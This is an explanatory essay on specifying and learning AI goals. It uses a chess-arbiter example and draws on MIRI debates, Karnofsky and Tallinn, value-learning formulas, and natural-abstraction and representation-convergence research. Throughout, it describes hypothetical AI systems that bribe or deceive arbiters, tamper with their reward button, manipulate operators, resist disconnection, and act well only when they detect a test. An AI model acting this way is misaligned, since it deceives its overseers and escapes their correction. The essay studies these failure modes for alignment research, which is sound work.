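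The test also leaves out the arbiter. The programmer could include the arbiter by adding a button for the arbiter to press when the AI has won, and making the AI's goal a press of that button. This encodes the announced result almost exactly, but it has the same flaws. The AI can bribe or deceive the arbiter, or press the button itself with its gripper.

A button is treacherous because it works at first. According to a reply to Bensinger, the button keeps the AI in line while the AI can't outwit people. As the AI approaches human ability, it gains a reason to tell its makers that the button has taught it to be good. Once it is far beyond them, it turns all available matter into button circuitry. Another reader thought the AI might destroy itself before then. A press matters only because it sets an electrical pin on a processor, and the pin matters only because it changes some memory cells,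 so a clever machine would skip the button and set the cells directly, working further inward until its hardware stopped functioning. But a machine that foresaw this would be little safer, because it would want to keep its circuits in repair and keep people away from them.

A third programmer might distrust single signals and train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases. It would study thousands of past games, each marked as a fair win or not, and its output would become the AI's goal. This comes closest to the considered verdict, and it is also the kind of proposal that Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, attacked in 2008. (He was answering Hibbard's plan to recognise smiles.)

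Yudkowsky told a story, which he said might not be true, about researchers who wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. They had 100 photographs of forest with tanks and 100 without. They trained the network on half of each set, and it then classified the other half perfectly. The Pentagon ran its own tests and found that the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Testing on the held-back photographs didn't reveal this because they were taken on the same days as the training photographs.

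The examples leave many possible classifications open. Suppose the classifier describes every game by ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether there is checkmate on the board and whether money changed hands. That allows 2¹⁰, or 1,024, kinds of game. If people label 1,000 of them, the remaining 24 can be labeled in 2²⁴ ways, almost 17 million, all of which agree with every example. Real inputs allow far more classifications. Yudkowsky considered black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side. There are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ such images, and the number of ways to sort them into two groups is 2 raised to the power of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶.

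These counts can mislead, since nearly all of the 17 million labellings are patternless and no sensible learner would pick one. But they do show that something besides the examples determines which labelling a learner picks. Yudkowsky called it inductive bias, the learner's built-in preference for some patterns over others, and he saw no reason why it should match what the user has in mind. He was especially doubtful about categories whose edges depend on human values, because new technology can create cases that raise considerations nobody needed before. His example was Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged woman on life support. No collection of pictures of living and dead ancient Greeks contains the answer to whether switching off her life support would be murder. Robot grippers raise the same problem on a smaller scale. No arbiter had to consider them when giving the old verdicts, so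 those verdicts may contain nothing that bears on them.

Even a classifier that agreed with good arbiters about every game could be exploited, because it classifies recordings and a strong optimiser can make them. For example, the optimiser could build a replica of the hall, hire actors, and stage and record a beautiful game.

The last resort is a dictionary-style definition, such as defining an arbiter as "a person whom the organiser of an event has appointed to supervise its games and apply the Laws". The AI could then get an accomplice to start a chess club and appoint a friend as arbiter. If the definition requires a recognised qualification, the AI could bribe a qualified arbiter who needs money. If it requires honesty, the AI could find an honest arbiter and hide the relevant facts. If it requires the arbiter to know the relevant facts, someone has to define "relevant", which is hardly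 easier than defining a fair win. To apply any of these definitions, the machine must also be able to detect who is a person and who has appointed whom, which requires sensors, signals or classifiers with the same weaknesses as before.

These arguments suggest that a programmer who has fixed every failure they can think of should expect a more capable optimiser to find others. They don't prove that a correct encoding is impossible, and Yudkowsky himself called the problem with classifiers unpatchable but not unsolvable.

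### Why would only the goal be badly made?

It seems odd that, in these stories, programmers who can't define "arbiter" can still build a machine that outwits the human race. Alexander Kruel, who called himself a layman, pressed Bensinger on this. Kruel thought that goals and capabilities were bound together, and asked how a chess computer could beat people without having checkmate as its goal. On this view, a machine needs a clear goal to tell which actions are useful and whether a change to itself is an improvement. If the goal were too vague to separate success from failure, the machine might not work at all.

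He then argued that the drives MIRI expected in an advanced AI, such as protecting itself and acquiring resources, are vague ideas too. To overpower people, the machine would need a detailed idea of what "winning" means in every kind of conflict, and he thought it would be strange for its designers to get all of that right and only the intended goal wrong. He compared such a machine to a self-driving car that is excellent at avoiding damage to itself but runs over as many people as possible.

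Bensinger answered that general ability can serve a goal nobody built it for, since humans win at chess even though evolution didn't design them for it and checkmate isn't their final goal. Nobody has to write the drives by hand either, because an AI that can plan and whose goal is to get a button pressed will work out that it needs electricity and that people may try to disconnect it.

This answers the claim, in the self-driving car example, that designers would have to encode every drive separately, but it does not answer Kruel's other point.

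A system needs a goal clear enough to guide its actions. This seems to be a problem for the designers, because the button and the checkmate test are clear, but the considered verdict, which is what they want, is the vaguest of the candidates. A team that needs a goal its machine can use from the first day has a reason to choose one of the clearer goals, even though those are bad ones.

### From written goals to trained ones

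Another complaint is that Bensinger's argument assumes a hand-coded utility function, and nobody builds AI that way any more. A later critic pointed out that large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, don't have one. (Matthew Barnett has used the same models to make a related criticism of MIRI.) The complaint succeeds against the first step of the seed AI argument, where programmers must write a goal for a machine that can't yet read. Developers now build a system that can read, and then shape its behaviour.

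MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) restates the difficulty for modern AIs, which developers grow instead of designing. In an interview that MIRI quotes, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton says that people designed the learning algorithm, which then produced complicated networks from data in ways that nobody really understands. MIRI divides the resulting problem in two. Outer alignment means picking the right goal, and all four encodings of the arbiter goal fail at it. Inner alignment means getting any particular goal into the system at all. MIRI considers this second problem more fundamental, and says developers are extremely far from being able to "make wishes" with a superintelligence, even foolish ones.

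In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, people rate a system's outputs, and training makes highly rated kinds of output more common. The ratings work much like presses of the arbiter's button. But the hand-coded AI had the button press as its goal, whereas a trained AI ends up with whatever internal machinery happened to get the button pressed. In closely supervised games, each time the arbiter presses the button, the opponent also stops playing and a result goes on the scoresheet. An AI that aims at any one of the three would get the same presses. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* makes the general point that a system's behaviour leaves much about its goal undetermined.

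MIRI's main evidence that training will settle on the wrong goal is human evolution. Natural selection selected for one simple thing, the spread of genes, and it produced creatures that like sweet and fatty food. Those tastes were a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. MIRI concedes that deep learning is much less random than natural selection, but says that both find simple solutions that work well enough and then build on them. The comparison is suggestive, though developers, unlike evolution, can look at what went wrong and change the training on purpose. MIRI answers that passing tests is weak evidence, since an AI can give the desired answers on an ethics test without having the values behind them.

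One reader of the essay noticed that its argument seems to require inner alignment to be about equally hard for every goal. The reader's counterexample was the goal of gathering as much power as possible at little risk to oneself. Training would probably instil that goal in a superintelligence easily, because power is useful for nearly every other goal and the system would pursue it anyway. Nobody should want to give a system that goal, but it shows that some goals are easier to instil than others. A pessimist about the arbiter example therefore has to show that winning fairly is hard to instil, and the evolution of a sweet tooth doesn't show that.

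## The view that the goal can be learned before human-level intelligence

In the seed AI argument, programmers have to write the goal at the start because their machine can't yet understand them. Supporters of the third position think people will build machines that can learn the idea of a fair win from examples and conversation while still being worse than humans at most things. Nobody would then have to define "arbiter" in code. If a machine learned the wrong idea and bribed somebody in a practice game, its designers could see the mistake and try again to teach it.

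### Why the methods might arrive in time

Steinhardt gave an economic reason for optimism at the 2013 meeting. People want AI to achieve more and more complicated goals that nobody can specify by hand, so developers will look for other ways to specify them. According to MIRI's transcript, he thought people would have a lot of incentive to get this right even before superhuman AI. For example, a company could not sell an automatic chess coach that taught children to hide their opponent's pieces.

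Yudkowsky asked who was working on it. Steinhardt didn't know of anyone, and Yudkowsky expected that would still be true in 30 years. Part of that forecast looked wrong within four years. In 2017 Amodei told jefftk that his group at OpenAI had trained systems by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which was better, so nobody had to write down what made a clip good. A second model learned to predict people's choices, so people needed to compare only the clips where the predictions were most uncertain.

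But Amodei wasn't confident that such methods would keep up. He divided intelligence into predicting, acting on the predictions, and having complex goals, and said that most research had gone into the first two. If work on those got far enough ahead of work on the third, people might reach human-level AI with little practice at specifying complex goals. The danger would be greatest if human-level AI came soon, for instance by scaling up existing methods. He also expected companies to underinvest in safety research, because most of the benefits come later. Steinhardt's incentive is real, but it may be too weak to produce good methods in time.

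The designers also have to be able to tell whether a method has worked. *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"*, a LessWrong post, objects that some AIs designed to settle philosophical questions by consulting the minds of human philosophers would need superhuman power before they produced any answers, so nobody could test them safely. A commenter, evidently Christiano (he mentions "my indirect normativity proposal", an idea the post credits to Christiano), replied that this objection doesn't apply to an AI with a model of "what I would want". He argued that ordinary people can reason about such concepts, so they can see whether an AI that uses one is behaving sensibly, as long as it isn't deliberately deceptive.

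This seems right for the arbiter example. Any club player can tell that a machine has misunderstood if it counts a bribed win as a win. But a lot depends on the condition about deception, because an AI that wanted the announced result and realised that the club player was testing it would give all the right answers. Weak systems are more likely to meet the condition, and Christiano expected people to have time with them. He imagined that the transition to superhuman AI would take at least years, and put the chance of a fast takeoff at perhaps less than 10%. He also thought that any particular proposal was very unlikely to work, and that the arguments on both sides were extremely vague.

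### Karnofsky's program

In a May 2011 email, published in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Karnofsky wrote out his map-like AI as a few lines of code. The program has four steps:

1. One function turns the user's request into a rule for scoring outcomes.
2. A second function takes a possible action and a fixed body of data, and predicts the outcome.
3. The program goes through all the possible actions, scores each predicted outcome, and keeps the action with the highest score.
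4. It reports that action to the user, with its predicted consequences at different times.

Karnofsky called the first function "just a human-quality function for understanding what the speaker wants". Only the prediction function had to exceed what people and computers could do at the time. To handle the arbiter example, the program would have to understand "judged" as well as an ordinary listener does, and be superhuman only at predicting what happens next.

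Karnofsky asked Tallinn which function worried him. Tallinn chose the prediction function and raised no objection to the one that would have to understand the speaker. He thought that a function able to predict everything would need a complete question-answering AI inside it, and that treating it as a single line of code hid all the potential problems. Such an AI, he thought, might seize extra computing power to reach an answer, or give manipulative answers. Karnofsky replied that anyone who compares possible actions has to estimate their consequences without performing them. He said that people do this safely, and he didn't see why a calculation should interfere with the world.

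Karnofsky and Tallinn also disagreed about the order in which an AI would gain abilities. Karnofsky found it hard to imagine a machine that was generally worse than humans but could rewrite itself until it was better. He thought a computer that could outdo people at writing a general AI would probably already be a general AI. Tallinn answered that he knew lots of people, himself included, who were good at programming and bad at predicting other people. This is a fair reason not to assume that understanding comes first, although programmers who are bad at predicting people still know what "win the chess game" means.

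By the end, Tallinn thought Karnofsky was more than 99% confident that the first general AI would resemble this program, would have no side effects, and would not help anyone build a more dangerous kind. Tallinn put the probability of this below 10%, and probably below 1%. Karnofsky said the summary wasn't exactly his position but might be close enough.

A scoring rule as good as human judgment can also fail when combined with a superhuman search. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rule is wrong about only one plan in a million but gives each of those plans a top score. A search through a billion plans will find about 1,000 of them and could easily report one as the best plan. Human listeners rarely have this problem because they consider perhaps a dozen plans.

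Karnofsky relied on the user to read the program's plan and reject it if it was bad. At the 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky predicted that users would follow the program's advice without really understanding it. Steinhardt said he never follows Google Maps without understanding it, because its suggestions are so bad. But people check less as the suggestions improve. Yudkowsky imagined asking for a facility to cure malaria and getting a design that contained a small AI, labelled as an efficiency component. Amodei thought people would catch this by asking the program what would happen with and without the component, since the two predictions would eventually diverge. This check works if the program reports its predictions accurately and far enough ahead to show the difference.

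Christiano's comment suggests a different remedy, which is to leave the AI unsure about its goal. An AI that is uncertain what "good" means, and is fairly averse to risk, may choose a typical example of something good over an extreme one.

### Inferring a goal from a driver

Steinhardt gave the example of a program that learns a goal by watching an expert drive, so nobody has to write the goal by hand. The programmers supply a family of possible utility functions with adjustable weights for different surfaces. A smooth road with good grip is best, a bumpy road is worse, a slippery road is bad at speed, and leaving the road is very bad. The program looks for the weights that best explain the driver's choices.

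In an invented example, a driver dislikes each metre of smooth road by 1 unit and each metre of bumpy road by *b* units. The driver takes a smooth detour of 1,200 metres to avoid 1,000 metres of bumps, so 1,000*b* is at least 1,200. The next day the smooth detour is 1,600 metres long and the driver takes the bumpy road, so 1,000*b* is at most 1,600. From these two trips, the program can calculate that *b* is between 1.2 and 1.6 without the driver having to state a value, which the driver might not have been able to do.

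Yudkowsky asked whether the programmers had already sorted the roads into types, which they had. He said he would be very impressed by a program that came up with the concept of slipperiness by itself. To show what was missing, he described an AI that has never heard of video games and watches someone play *Super Mario Bros.* The player jumps on one enemy, dodges another and eats a mushroom. The AI would have to form the concept of survival, notice that all these actions lead to it, and guess that survival is what the player wanted.

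Steinhardt admitted that the driving program was far from a general solution, but he wasn't sure that it was much cruder than the methods AIs used to learn beliefs. He cared about how indirect the supervision was. A driving program can copy someone doing the same task it will do. A program that learns about fair play from arbiters' verdicts gets less direct supervision, because the verdicts are about other people's games. If it already has concepts such as "bribed" and "informed", it only needs to learn how much weight to give each one. Otherwise it has to form them first, and Yudkowsky expected that commercial AI wouldn't be able to do this until a sudden jump in ability.

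### Choosing under several possible goals

A value learner can also keep several possible goals in play while it gathers evidence. The philosopher Steve Petersen describes one design of this kind in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016). It is Bostrom's proposal, based on a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey. In simplified form, the system gives each candidate goal *g* a probability of being the right one, and updates it by Bayes' rule when evidence *e* comes in:

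*P*(*g* | *e*) = *P*(*e* | *g*) × *P*(*g*) / *P*(*e*).

Here *P*(*g*) is the probability before the evidence, and *P*(*e* | *g*), the likelihood, is how probable the evidence would be if *g* were right. The system then chooses the action *a* with the highest expected value,

*V*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*g* | *e*) × *U*(*a*, *g*),

where the sum runs over all the candidate goals and *U*(*a*, *g*) is how well the system expects *a* to turn out by the standard of *g*.

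Suppose an AI considers the three readings of the arbiter goal. Its operator first rejects a win that came from a bribed arbiter, then accepts an arbiter's good-faith ruling on a point the rules leave open. All the numbers are invented.

| Reading | Starting probability | Likelihood of the rejection | Likelihood of the acceptance | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced result | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.06 |
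| Result under the rules | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| Considered verdict | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.77 |

For each reading, the AI multiplies the starting probability by the two likelihoods. The products are 0.018, 0.054 and 0.243, which add up to 0.315. Dividing each product by that total gives the last column. The first verdict nearly rules out the announced-result reading, and the second separates the other two.

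Suppose the AI is losing a game. If it plays on honestly, it has a 30% chance of winning on any reading. If it bribes the arbiter, it has a 99% chance of being announced the winner but no chance of winning on the other two readings. With the starting probabilities, the bribe is worth 0.4 × 0.99, or about 0.40, and honest play is worth 0.30, so the AI offers the bribe. After both verdicts, the bribe is worth only about 0.06, so the AI plays on honestly.

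It could also ask. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and his colleagues study what they call assistance games, in which a person and a machine both try to get the person what they want, but only the person knows what that is. Suppose the AI can ask the operator whether a bribe would be acceptable, and the operator answers truthfully at no cost. With the starting probabilities, the AI expects a yes 40% of the time and a no 60% of the time, so asking is worth

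0.4 × 0.99 + 0.6 × 0.30 ≈ 0.58,

which is better than bribing or playing on without asking. This AI has a reason to consult its operator even though nobody has told it to be polite. But the reason gets weaker as the AI becomes more confident. After the two verdicts, asking adds only about 0.04 to the value of its best option, compared with 0.18 at the start. If it were confident of the wrong reading, it would have little reason to ask when it most needed to.

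The formula also requires a common scale for the different goals. If a win counted for 100 points under the announced-result reading and 1 point under the others, the bribe would be worth about 5.7 and honest play about 2.0, even after both verdicts. The AI would then choose the bribe because of a reading with a probability of only 0.06.

### Petersen's argument that a learner would become ethical

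Petersen thinks a system that has to learn its goal may end up with a good one. He starts by agreeing with pessimists that complicated goals are impossible to write out in advance. Even "maximise paperclips" is complicated, because it leaves open whether to count a staple, a clip 20 nanometres long, or a clip made when there is no paper left for it to hold. If nobody can answer all such questions beforehand, a superintelligence will have to learn its final goal.

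Petersen argues that an AI can learn its final goal by seeking coherence. It tries to fit together its beliefs, the possible versions of its goal and the ways of achieving them, and it can revise any of these. This is his answer to a problem he calls Hume's dilemma, which seems to make such learning impossible. If an AI changes its goal for a reason, the reason seems to come from some deeper goal, which must have been its final goal all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the AI hasn't learned anything. Coherence avoids the dilemma, he argues, because it is substantial enough to guide the AI's reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself.

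An AI with coherent plans has to cooperate with its later versions. Since people or the AI itself can copy and rewrite software, there is no sharp line between a later version and a separate successor. The AI designs its successors to pursue its goals, and it can see that its designers made it to pursue theirs in the same way. So an AI that was unsure what "win" meant would consider why its designers wanted it to win, and discover that they wanted a fair game. Even if the designer were a mad scientist, the AI would find no sharp line between the designer's goals and other people's. It would try to reconcile them all, which Petersen thinks is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

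If Petersen is right, the timing matters less, because a system that started learning late would still be drawn toward what people meant. But he was playing devil's advocate, and he put the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. His argument combines six main claims, and even if each had an independent 82% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true would be only about 30%. As he admits, the argument also doesn't cover goals simple enough to need no learning, such as making as many clips as possible of one exact alloy, shape and size, and getting the arbiter's button pressed may be one of them.

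The step from successors back to designers seems the weakest. Many adults know exactly what their parents hoped they would become and coherently choose something else. An AI could likewise know why its designers built it and treat this as merely a fact about its past. Their intentions would shape its goal only if it learned in a way that treated them as evidence about what the goal is.

### Someone still has to say what counts as evidence

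In the worked example, somebody had to supply the three readings and the likelihoods. Petersen says Dewey's model "pushes most of the problem back a step" in this way, since nobody knows how to specify the standard by which the system judges candidate goals. *Superintelligence 21*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, lists two of the missing pieces as research questions: what probabilities an AI should initially assign to which goals, and what evidence should inform it about its values.

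Mistakes in the likelihoods may not matter much. If the AI thought that an operator who wanted the announced result would reject a bribed win 30% of the time, instead of 5%, the considered verdict would still be the most probable goal, at 0.60. Leaving a goal off the list is worse. If the considered verdict were missing, the AI would use the same evidence to assign a probability of 0.75 to the result under the rules and 0.25 to the announced result. More evidence could never make it adopt the considered verdict, because a probability that starts at zero stays at zero.

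Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that if designers want evidence to change an AI's goal as well as its beliefs, they have to code this explicitly, using what he called a meta-utility function. He expected getting this function right to be 10% of the work, and making sure it kept working while the AI improved itself to be the other 90%. Steinhardt thought that once the function was right, the AI would work out its particular goal much as it would any other fact, so a fault that spoiled the goal might also spoil the AI's beliefs.

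The designers' task becomes easier because they no longer have to define a fair win. Instead, they have to write a rule for learning from people, which could serve for chess, hospitals and much else. But a badly written learning rule would be as hard for the AI to notice as a badly written goal.

### A learner can influence its teacher

The AI may also be able to affect the evidence. Suppose that after the two verdicts it talks its operator into saying that a bribe would be fine. The likelihoods for approving a bribe are the reverse of those for rejecting one, so they are 0.95 for the announced result and 0.1 for the other two readings. If the AI treats the approval as ordinary evidence, the probability of the announced-result reading rises from about 0.06 to 0.37. In the losing position, the bribe is then worth 0.36 and honest play 0.30, so the one approval the AI obtained is enough to make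 it offer the bribe.

Yudkowsky thought manipulation would defeat most plans that depend on people supervising an AI. He told anyone who proposed keeping humans in the loop, "You're doomed, it will manipulate you". Amodei suggested limiting how many rounds of feedback the AI could go through before its designers had to change it significantly, and letting it store as little as possible between rounds. Yudkowsky replied that whatever caused the manipulation the first time would cause it again after a reset. Amodei then proposed a sharper test, which was whether the AI's plans included people's reactions to what it said. Yudkowsky was still worried, because manipulating people helps with almost any goal.

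Bayes' rule offers some protection. An AI that knows it can talk the operator into anything should consider a yes equally likely whichever reading of the goal is right, so a yes shouldn't change its probabilities. More generally, a learner with accurate likelihoods can't expect to shift its own probabilities in a direction it chooses. The danger therefore comes from likelihoods that treat a coaxed answer as freely given. Designers would have to get these likelihoods right, which would be easier while the AI is still bad at coaxing.

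### Ten thousand good trials

Even if an AI seems to learn the right goal while it is weak, a change of context may still surprise its designers. At the 2013 meeting, Steinhardt asked Yudkowsky whether he distrusted all statistical guarantees. Yudkowsky answered, "I trust statistical guarantees to do what the guarantee actually says." He would trust a prediction about the next draw from a barrel after 1,000 independent draws from the same barrel. On the same assumptions, 10,000 trials without a failure would be strong evidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%, since a higher rate would produce such a run less than 5% of the time.

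A superintelligence, however, would face situations unlike those it learned from, for two reasons Yudkowsky gave. It may rewrite its own code, and each rewrite could permanently change what it pursues. It will also be able to change things it could not affect while it was weak.

In the worked example, the probabilities stay at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 even if the operator accepts the results of 10,000 clean games, because each acceptance is equally likely on every reading. The two awkward cases raised the probability of the considered-verdict reading from 0.3 to 0.77. Designers therefore learn more from a few well-chosen cases than from any number of clean games. They can, for example, stage a game with an arbiter who seems willing to take money and see what the AI does.

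This test helps as long as the AI can't tell that the arbiter is an actor. An AI that could tell might behave well for the actor and bribe the arbiter only in a real game. Karnofsky expected future researchers to have much better tools for such tests, and told Yudkowsky that the right laboratory is one where "you're able to poke your AI". Yudkowsky said he would be much more optimistic if he expected a series of gradually larger AI disasters that people could plot on neat charts. He didn't expect that, because he thought the worst problems would appear only after an AI had begun to improve itself rapidly.

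What the designers can learn in time therefore depends partly on how quickly AI improves. If it improves gradually, there should be a period when it is clever enough to think of a bribe but not to hide one, and its designers will catch it. Christiano's transition of several years would allow time for this. In Tallinn's hard takeoff, the period could end before the designers had time to test the AI in another game.

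## Does predicting people force a system to form the right concept?

People can teach a system a goal only if it has, or can form, the concept they are trying to teach. If every system that predicts people well must form the concept of a fair win, designers only have to connect that concept to the system's choices. But if a system can predict people just as well using some other concept, designers may end up with a system that predicts arbiters extremely well but contains nothing that matches what they meant. The three positions differ first on which of these is true.

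### How prediction corrects beliefs

Yudkowsky's remark in MIRI's transcript that "reality bites back" at false beliefs is a fair description of how a neural network learns to predict. The network gives a probability to each thing that might come next. The training program then computes a loss of −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the network gave to what actually came next. Suppose the network gives a 90% probability to an arbiter letting the displaced rook stand. If the arbiter does, the loss is about 0.15 bits. If the arbiter sends the players back to the earlier position, the loss is about 3.3 bits. The program then adjusts the network's internal numbers in the direction that would have made the loss smaller, without anyone having to identify which belief was wrong.

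Goals get no such correction, because an AI that wants the announced result and an AI that wants the considered verdict can make the same forecasts and incur the same losses. Yudkowsky restated the point in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), writing that there is something like a single answer to what the environment is like, and that a simple training process pushes systems toward it, whereas a choice of utility function has "unbounded degrees of freedom". Designers can supply the correction themselves by penalising behaviour they dislike, but only when they notice it.

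Even beliefs don't always get corrected. At the 2013 meeting, Muehlhauser recalled Yudkowsky's example of an AI whose built-in method of induction was so narrow that it could never represent certain true hypotheses. Such cases are rare. More commonly, and more importantly for the arbiter example, a system gets corrected only about the things it predicts. A system that forecasts the arbiter's announcements will get better at forecasting them, but its idea of a fair win will improve only if flaws in that idea sometimes lead to wrong forecasts.

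### The argument over natural categories

The people at the 2013 meeting disagreed about how often that happens. Yudkowsky again used the example of Terri Schiavo. He said that whether she counts as a person isn't a natural category, because the answer depends on what somebody values and a learner could draw the line elsewhere without getting any prediction wrong. According to MIRI's summary, Steinhardt, Karnofsky and Amodei all thought it was.

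Steinhardt expected an AI to form such categories in order to predict people. Yudkowsky replied that whatever category it formed for human agreement would also include every way of tricking people into agreeing. People answer the same question differently depending on how it is worded, and a system that ignored this would make prediction errors that would push it to correct the mistake. For the same reason, a system that predicts arbiters' decisions has to count the bribed win and the win with the displaced rook among the games that arbiters announce as wins, or its predictions will be less accurate.

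Karnofsky asked whether there was really no natural difference between whatever makes people say "yay" and what a reasonable person would call flourishing. Amodei thought the brains of a crack addict and someone living a fulfilled life must be doing very different things. Yudkowsky agreed that a system would model the two people differently. But he thought no prediction would force it to divide all humans into those who are flourishing and those who aren't, because a system that understood each person in enough detail could predict them without that distinction.

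Steinhardt argued that a system would predict people better if it separated their reasons for agreeing instead of treating agreement as a black box. People may agree because they have thought the matter over, because someone appealed to their emotions, or because someone "zapped their cerebral cortex". The reason affects what they do later. An arbiter who ruled after careful thought will probably defend the ruling on appeal, one whom the AI deceived will reverse it when video exposes the deception, and one who was bribed may do neither. A forecaster that lumped these cases together would get the later behavior wrong. Steinhardt said that a good forecaster's categories would include a person's "actual desires". This would be one of maybe a thousand such concepts, and the AI might not treat it as special. He granted that nothing would yet connect the concept to the AI's actions.

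Yudkowsky conceded that the different reasons for agreeing are natural categories, but he thought an AI could still ignore some questions about human preferences that matter to him. According to prospect theory, a theory of how people choose under risk, a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Yudkowsky would want to know what a person would prefer without this quirk. An AI that only wanted to make paperclips would have no reason to ask, since the people it has to outmaneuver all have the quirk.

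The considered verdict involves questions of both kinds. Later events often settle the question "What would this arbiter rule if she knew about the rook?", because facts come out and players appeal, so a forecaster gains by answering it well. "What would she rule if nothing had influenced her?" is more like Yudkowsky's question about prospect theory, because no arbiter is ever free of influence and no observation can settle it. Yudkowsky thought that the absence of manipulation was an unnatural category. Muehlhauser added that to say what counts as manipulation, one might already need something like coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's term for what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. Prediction therefore seems likely to produce most of the considered verdict, but not its vaguest part, the absence of manipulation.

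### What the arbiter's mistakes cost in bits

The amount of data affects which concept fits best, as an example with invented numbers shows. A common way to compare two models of the same data is to add the bits needed to write down each model to the bits needed to write down the data using that model, then choose the model with the smaller total.

Suppose an arbiter judges 1,000 games and errs twice. One model applies the Laws of Chess and expects an error 0.2% of the time. With its help, each correct verdict costs −log₂ 0.998, or about 0.003 bits, and each mistake costs −log₂ 0.002, or about 9 bits. The total is

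998 × 0.0029 + 2 × 8.97 ≈ 21 bits.

A second model also describes the arbiter well enough to predict both mistakes. This saves those 21 bits, so the second model is better only if its description of the arbiter's failings takes fewer than 21 extra bits, which is less than three characters of plain text. On this evidence, the better model is the one that contains the rules and treats the arbiter's mistakes as noise.

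With a million games and the same error rate, the arbiter makes 2,000 mistakes, and predicting them all saves about 20,800 bits. That is enough for roughly a page of text describing what she overlooks and whose money she takes. The second model can also save bits without predicting every mistake. If all the mistakes happen in the 10,000 games that end in a time scramble, a model that includes only this fact needs about 7,200 bits for the verdicts, which still saves 13,600. More data therefore favours the announced result as the best fit to the verdicts.

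The saving exists only if the mistakes follow a pattern, since no model can compress purely random errors. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that human raters make errors that are "regular, compactly describable, predictable", so the best explanation of their answers also predicts the errors.

But the winning model still contains the rules. By far the shortest description of a million announcements gives the correct result and then lists the circumstances in which the arbiter departs from it. A capable system may well represent all three readings this way, a small-scale version of Steinhardt's thousand concepts. The danger comes when somebody makes the model's output the goal, because that output is the announced result, which may not be the correct one.

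### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, has tried to say in general which concepts any good predictor would form. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that many different minds and machines learn to use similar abstractions, because the world itself makes some summaries more useful than others. In the slides Wentworth, in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, uses, the leading example is a gas. Its exact state is an enormous list of numbers, but pressure, volume and temperature are nearly all that matters to anything far away. In symbols, *f*(*X*) is a good summary of *X* if

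*P*(*Y* | *X*) = *P*(*Y* | *f*(*X*))

for every *Y* that is far from *X*.

A finished chess game also has many details, such as the exact angle of each knight, that make no difference a week later. The problem is that the announced result does fairly well on this test, since ratings, prize money and the next round's pairings all depend on it. What really happened affects events beyond the game mainly through people who know about it and may talk.

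A later version of the idea gives exact conditions. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents that make the same predictions about an environment but explain them with different hidden variables. They ask when one agent can be certain that its variables translate into the other's. Two conditions turn out to be necessary and sufficient for the guarantee:

- **Mediation.** Anyone who knows the variable learns nothing more about one part of the world from the other parts.
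- **Redundancy.** Anyone who loses sight of one part can still work out the variable from the rest.

If someone tosses a bent coin 1,000 times, the coin's bias approximately meets both conditions. Once the bias is known, seeing one toss doesn't help predict another, and any 999 tosses are almost as good as all 1,000 for estimating the bias. The identity of the player who gave checkmate also comes close, because both scoresheets, the video and the spectators' memories all give the same answer. The right ruling on the robot's grippers fails the redundancy condition badly. If nobody has ever considered the case, the world contains no traces from which two agents could both recover the ruling.

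A later version of the paper, *Natural Latents* (2025), gives a reason to expect predictors to form such variables. A system that has to pass its information through a narrow channel somewhere will tend to keep the smallest summary that still connects the parts. This is an intuition rather than a proved result. The theorem covers translation only in principle, and agents still face the hard task of working out which word goes with which variable. *Natural Abstractions*, a LessWrong post that formalises several of Wentworth's results, also criticises his programme's progress to date, methods and relevance to alignment.

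### Do different networks form the same concepts?

If Wentworth is right, neural networks that learn separately should end up with similar internal representations. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed a similar idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes it as the claim that pictures and texts are partial views of one underlying reality, which networks come to represent in increasingly similar ways as they grow and improve. To test this, researchers give the same items to two networks and check whether both place similar items close together.

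In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that the networks' size alone can produce much of the apparent agreement between them. Many measures compare the overall layout of two networks' representations. On these measures, even unrelated networks get a positive score, and the score grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of test items. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. For networks with 24 and 32 layers, this means reporting the highest of 768 scores, which can be high by chance.

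Their remedy is to shuffle the items many times, so that the picture of a dog might go with the caption for a bridge, and to recompute the score each time. Only the excess over the shuffled scores counts as agreement. After this correction, most of the convergence in overall layout disappeared, but agreement about neighbours survived, even between vision and language. The networks agreed on which items were close to each other but not on how close. Researchers measure agreement about neighbours by listing each item's *k* nearest neighbours in both networks and counting the overlap. Chance gives an overlap of *k*/(*n* − 1) for *n* items, or 1% for ten neighbours among 1,001 items. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also describes the neighbour result as robust, and tests stricter versions in which the distances must match too.

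So two networks may both place "arbiter" near "referee" and "umpire" but arrange their other concepts differently. Their agreement on these similar words is encouraging for ordinary uses of "arbiter", but is little evidence about cases very unlike familiar ones.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a more negative result for language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Models with random, untrained parameters were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 against 0.612 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. This suggests that much of the similarity comes from the networks' common design, and that training makes them less alike. The paper concludes that language models come to share a representation of their inputs but process it differently afterwards. Gröger and colleagues found that the score it uses, centred kernel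 alignment, is sensitive to network size, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

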